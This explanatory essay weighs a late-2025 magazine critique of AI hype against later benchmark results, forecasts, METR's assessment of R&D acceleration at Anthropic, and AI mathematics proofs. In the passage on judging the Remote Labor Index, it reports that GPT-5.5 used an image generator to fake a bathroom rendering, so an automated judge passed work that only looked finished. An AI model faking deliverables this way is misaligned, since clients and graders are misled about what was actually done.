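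Even if the 90% figure were correct, it would be weak evidence about productivity. In METR's first trial, tasks done with AI produced 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take, but they took longer than tasks done without it.

### Agents on freelance jobs

Heaven's evidence that agents failed at simple office tasks came from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 322 simple, well-defined jobs that clients had posted and paid for, ranging from data entry and translation to engineering drawings and small pieces of software. Expert freelancers wrote between 5 and 20 criteria for each job, and an agent's work passed only if it met every criterion marked critical or important. When an agent failed, a freelancer usually explained what was wrong and the agent tried once more.

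| Model | Completed alone | Completed after feedback | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 71% |

The often repeated claim that human help improves results by "up to 70%" refers to the relative gain for GPT-5, the model that started lowest. In percentage points, the gains were 11 to 14. With human help, the best agent completed about half of the jobs, so the 70% is not a completion rate.

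Upwork sells human freelance work, so it benefits from the conclusion that AI works best with a freelancer's help. All seven authors work there, and freelancers on the platform did the grading. The agents had no web access and only basic file tools, although many of the sales and marketing jobs involved finding potential customers, so their scores when working alone are partly a result of the set-up. No agent got a second attempt without feedback, so some of the improvement may come from trying again.

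Results varied widely by type of work. Claude Sonnet 4 alone completed 68% of the software jobs but 21% of the administrative ones. Yi and colleagues also calculate that human feedback pays for itself when the job is worth more than the extra cost divided by the extra chance of success. If feedback costs $10 and raises the chance by 12 percentage points, for example, the job must be worth more than about $83. For a job worth less, it makes more sense to accept the agent's failures.

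The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is considerably harder. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and count a project as automated only if the agent's work is at least as good. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent automated six of the projects, or 2.5%.

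That score was soon out of date. By the summer of 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. In November, its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes the November figures from Anthropic's own comparisons.

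Better models account for only part of the rise. By the summer, agents had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. These changes make the later scores a better guide to what a determined customer could get, but they also make it harder to tell how much the models themselves had improved.

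Judging the work is also difficult. The Center for AI Safety tuned an automated judge to match human verdicts on older models, then tried it on newer ones. It passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whereas people had passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a rendering of a bathroom, which a judge could discover only by opening the crude 3D model supplied with it. A benchmark whose graders can't operate the software may therefore reward work that only looks finished.

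Benchmarks also leave out much of what an employee does. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, has since tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65% for the leading models. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two results are compatible, since someone still has to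 finish a report that does two-thirds of what the manager asked for. Epoch is one small organisation and tested only its own kind of work, but its staff know better than most graders what a good result looks like.

Altman's forecast that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce did not come true that year, except perhaps among programmers. Heaven's verdict of "miles off" was fair in December 2025, when the best agent could do one freelance project in forty. Eleven months later the best could do two in five. Heaven's verdict on the forecast still stands, but by late 2026 the same evidence was far out of date as a description of what agents could do.

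### Law and materials

Kim's article on lawyers cites two benchmark scores. The best models earned 37% of the available points on the hardest legal problems in a test by Scale AI. The best model met 77.9% of the criteria on legal tasks in an index by Mercor, a company that hires experts to train and test AI. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of problems. Neither score measures the share of legal jobs that AI could do, and missing one criterion, for example by inventing a precedent, can ruin an otherwise good legal document.

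Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page describes a newer test that is closer to everyday work. Its tasks take professionals several hours and require an agent to work across several programs. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5%, give or take 4.7 points. The score combines corporate law, investment banking and consulting, so it can't be compared directly with the older legal figures, but it suggests that agents now handle much longer assignments than the ones Kim wrote about.

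On employment, Kim notes that 93.4% of 2024 American law graduates had jobs within ten months, the highest rate on record. This is good evidence that AI had not eliminated most legal jobs by early 2025. It is weaker evidence about the future, because large law firms choose their recruits a year or more ahead, and many of these graduates had offers before useful agents existed. The figures can't refute Goldman Sachs's estimate for legal work, which has no date attached, but they count against the prediction that lawyers would be among the first to lose their jobs.

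Rotman's subject, the discovery of new materials, shows that a predicted material can be far from a usable product. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AI had found 380,000 new stable crystals. "Stable" here means that, according to calculations, the crystal should not break down into other compounds. It doesn't mean that anyone has made the crystal, or that it conducts electricity well or stores energy. DeepMind said that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which supports the calculations but doesn't show that the crystals are useful. Two materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Some entries were minor variations on known materials.

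The critics objected mainly to the word "discovery", and they seem right about that. A long list of candidates can still save chemists time if someone then makes and tests the promising ones, which takes months or years in a laboratory. When Rotman wrote in December 2025, startups were raising large sums to automate that step, but no material found by AI had yet become a clear commercial success.

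## Whether progress had slowed

One possible reason for the poor results of 2025 is that the models had stopped improving quickly. Heaven denied that progress had hit a wall, but he wrote that updates were "no longer the step changes they once were", and gave GPT-5 as his main example.

### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and complaints began the same day. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025) quotes an AI researcher who accepted that the model would be better than its predecessors but called it "a disappointment relative to what people were expecting". Two days later Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, declared the "era of boundary-breaking advancements" over and said that LLMs had entered their "Samsung Galaxy era". Heaven takes up the comparison, writing that new smartphones used to be exciting but that, to most people, this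 year's iPhone looks and feels a lot like last year's.

Writers who went through the test results were calmer. Marcus, one of the best-known critics of LLMs, saw "good progress on many fronts" but no giant leap in *GPT-5 hot take*. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, found the model roughly level with rivals from Google and xAI on PhD-level science questions. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, it improved about as much as the trend predicted. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* also placed the model on the trend line and called it "nothing like a step change".

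Much of the disappointment came from the launch and the name. GPT-5 had technical bugs in its first days, and OpenAI shut off its older models without warning, then quickly brought them back. Understanding AI considered disappointment inevitable, because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been such a large advance that people expected the same of anything called GPT-5. OpenAI had also already announced much of the improvement in December 2024, when it presented the reasoning model o3. A commentator quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-5* concluded that o3 should have been called GPT-5.

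Frequent releases also make each update look smaller. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every seven months. A company that releases one model every 29 months, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, shows an 18-fold improvement each time. If it releases one every three months, each model is about 35% better than the last, although progress is just as fast. Heaven could therefore be right about the updates even if progress had not slowed.

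### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

Lovely had made a related argument soon after GPT-5's launch, in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, which responded to that August's press coverage and not to the package. Lovely complained that critics compared GPT-5 with rival models a few months old, but remembered GPT-4 as an advance on much older technology.

A reporter at New Scientist had written that the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 were smaller on many benchmarks than those from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One of his examples was MMLU, a test of general knowledge, on which GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%. GPT-5 could therefore gain at most 14 points. Harder tests left more room for improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

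METR's time horizon avoids this ceiling. METR times skilled people on a range of programming tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. The table uses Lovely's figures, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

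| Model | Time horizon at 50% success | Gain over the model above | Months between them | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 9 seconds | | | |
| GPT-4 | 5 minutes | 33-fold | 34 | 6.7 months |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27-fold | 29 | 6.1 months |

Lovely concedes that the smaller gain suggests "a relative slowdown", but GPT-5 came after a shorter wait, and the horizon grew slightly faster per month than before. Epoch AI's somewhat different figures, gains of 36-fold and 25-fold, lead to the same conclusion, and Epoch considers both gains consistent with the long-term trend.

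Later data pointed to an acceleration. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates from METR's updated figures that the horizons of recent models doubled about every three and a half months, which means they grew roughly tenfold a year. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, they would grow a little over threefold a year. By February 2026 the trend had reached the general news. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported unease over the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

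These figures cover only programming, which AI companies work especially hard to improve, and the faster trend may partly reflect METR's choice of tasks. A model that fails half the time is also of limited use to an employer. But if progress in the underlying technology had slowed, progress in programming ought to have slowed too, and it didn't.

Newport makes a more careful case for a slowdown in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* Companies first pre-train a model on an enormous amount of text, then improve it by post-training, for example by rewarding it for correct answers. Newport compares pre-training to making a car and post-training to souping it up. He argues that larger pre-training runs stopped producing the expected gains, so companies turned to post-training, which raised scores on particular benchmarks but did not improve practical ability as much as earlier advances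 had.

The first half of this has some support. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the forecasters Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated, though they were very unsure, that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. But time horizons grew faster after the change of method, so the change can't have slowed progress on the tasks METR measures. Newport's doubt about practical ability is harder to dismiss, since METR's own trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025.

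### Sacks, Krishnan and the safety advocates

Some officials in Washington drew a much stronger conclusion from GPT-5 than Heaven did. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". A disappointing model is a reason to think AGI somewhat less likely in the next few years, but it can't refute forecasts whose deadlines were still two or more years away.

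Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, the group Sacks had in mind. Their reactions were less uniform than his label suggests:

- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that GPT-5 was about where the trend predicted.
- Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, thought progress was real but had become harder for ordinary users to see. He had nevertheless lengthened his own estimate of the time left before AGI, and was relieved: "Thank God we have more time."
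- David Krueger, also an AI researcher, thought people had overcorrected, though he agreed that agents had been underwhelming.
- Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was concerned about a loss of credibility when very short forecasts fail.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest".

Ladish's explanation is plausible, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe won't notice that it has become much better at mathematics. If the explanation is right, the public will also find it harder to check the claim of progress, so that claim needs support from measurements like METR's.

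Most of the people Lovely spoke to had lengthened their estimates slightly. This was awkward to admit because they had publicly argued that AI would become dangerous, which makes it better evidence than anything Sacks wrote that 2025 fell short of some expectations. The change was small compared with an earlier one in the other direction. Toner recalls that experts long expected AGI to take many decades, whereas most now expect it to take between a few years and 20.

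### How the forecasters did

Whether progress was slow depends on what people expected, and several groups had recorded their expectations. Epoch AI scored 421 people's predictions for 2025. Most of these people were junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, which put them among the most optimistic forecasters of AI progress.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
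|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Progress matched or beat the median forecast on four of the five benchmarks. Some respondents had an advantage because they answered after OpenAI announced o3, which had already raised the scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Even so, people who expected very fast technical progress in 2025 were largely right. They were much less accurate on questions other than benchmarks, underestimating AI companies' revenue by about half and overestimating how much the public would worry about AI.

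*AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Lifland, Kokotajlo and others, is a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a gain due after 13 months arrives after 20. By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but the result was unfavourable to them. Progress could still be fast at that rate, since few people had predicted anything as fast as the scenario.

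*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared a wider range of forecasters over 18 months. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

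Todd's own forecasts were also well short. In August 2025 he predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and that no model would reach 97% until 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% success, a stricter standard than the usual 50%, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. The faster trend that began in 2024 continued, but Todd had been unsure it would last and had often forecast something halfway between it and the older one.

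Todd answers the general complaint that AI is overhyped, not the package in particular. His comparison relies heavily on benchmarks and revenue, where AI did best. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, which is consistent with Heaven's complaint about promises to transform the economy.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on the pace of progress since the package appeared. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on released and unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

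The estimate is rough. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the speedup in messier work may be smaller. Still, all of these figures are above 1, and only a figure below 1 would indicate a slowdown.

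METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. Readers can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the estimate would imply for individual researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument goes as follows:

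1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the algorithms must improve by more than twice their old rate to double overall progress. If they used to supply half of it, for example, they must now improve three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, making the algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work.
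3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so the work must increase further just to maintain the new pace. Cotra arrives at a speedup of about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is weak support, because METR's trial showed that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster. Conversely, anyone who finds a tenfold speedup of researchers implausible has a reason to doubt that AI caused most of the doubling.

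Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress, to roughly double the earlier pace. The threshold is met if the company either observes such an acceleration or expects one. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models.

Heaven could not fairly be expected to have seen this acceleration in December 2025, because it had started only about two months earlier and part of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz accepts that, from public models alone, someone could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

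### Discoveries in mathematics

Heaven listed scientific discoveries among the unkept promises. Altman had predicted that systems capable of "novel insights" would arrive in 2026, and in mathematics they did. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. Todd writes that AI "seems to have" solved it, but that formal validation could take several years. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single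 prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. Todd had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, did predict rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

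The proofs show that AI can produce important knowledge that no person had, which was in serious doubt when the package appeared. But mathematics is a favourable case, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can often check it. New materials and medicines still have to go through slow physical tests, so the proofs don't show that the promised cures are close.

### Whether language models lead to AGI

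Heaven's claim that LLMs are "not the doorway" to AGI is separate from the question of speed. It relies on Sutskever's remark that models generalise poorly, meaning that they need far more examples than people do to learn something and apply it less well to new cases. Such models can still improve if companies keep giving them more to learn from. Companies can produce huge numbers of practice problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark the answers. They can't easily do so for running a hospital ward, where the results of a decision may take months to appear. Sutskever's remark is therefore a reason to expect progress to be uneven, but not a particular reason to expect it to stop.

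The mathematical results count against a strong version of the remark. A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and doing something new, and he was wrong. But the results show only that models can apply what they have learned to new problems within mathematics. Solving open problems doesn't test whether models can carry skills from one field to another, or learn much of what they know from a few examples, as people do.

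Karpathy's rule that chatbots beat the average person but not the expert has held up less well. It was a sensible explanation of AI's small economic effect in 2025, but an AI system has since solved problems on which mathematicians were stuck, outdoing the experts in at least one field. The rule still seems about right for other work, judging by Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's tasks.

Marcus continues to reject forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. He published a list of objections in 2026, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, that he had drafted the previous summer. He wrote that LLMs failed to follow basic instructions, invented facts, coped badly with unfamiliar situations and lacked a stable picture of the world, and that nobody had a principled solution. He also saw no evidence that they could outcompete human scientists except in menial work, but results in mathematics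 have since made that objection out of date. His complaint about reliability is stronger, because a brilliant proof does not make up for unreliability in routine work.

The magazine has stood by the package. In its entry for the 2026 Online Journalism Awards, it described the articles as a fresh look at what generative AI is "really capable of" and praised Heaven for avoiding scaremongering and boosterism.

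Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an LLM. Todd attributes recent progress to pre-training, learning by reward, letting models work longer on each question, and the software that turns them into agents. If a system built from all of these reached AGI, the two sides could still disagree about whether it was an LLM or an LLM with additions. Their forecasts, none of which has come due, are also far apart. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of programming was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, and both expected superintelligence to take a year or two more. Cotra wrote in November that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings would bring superintelligence within a year, while Marcus thinks 10 to 20 years is possible.
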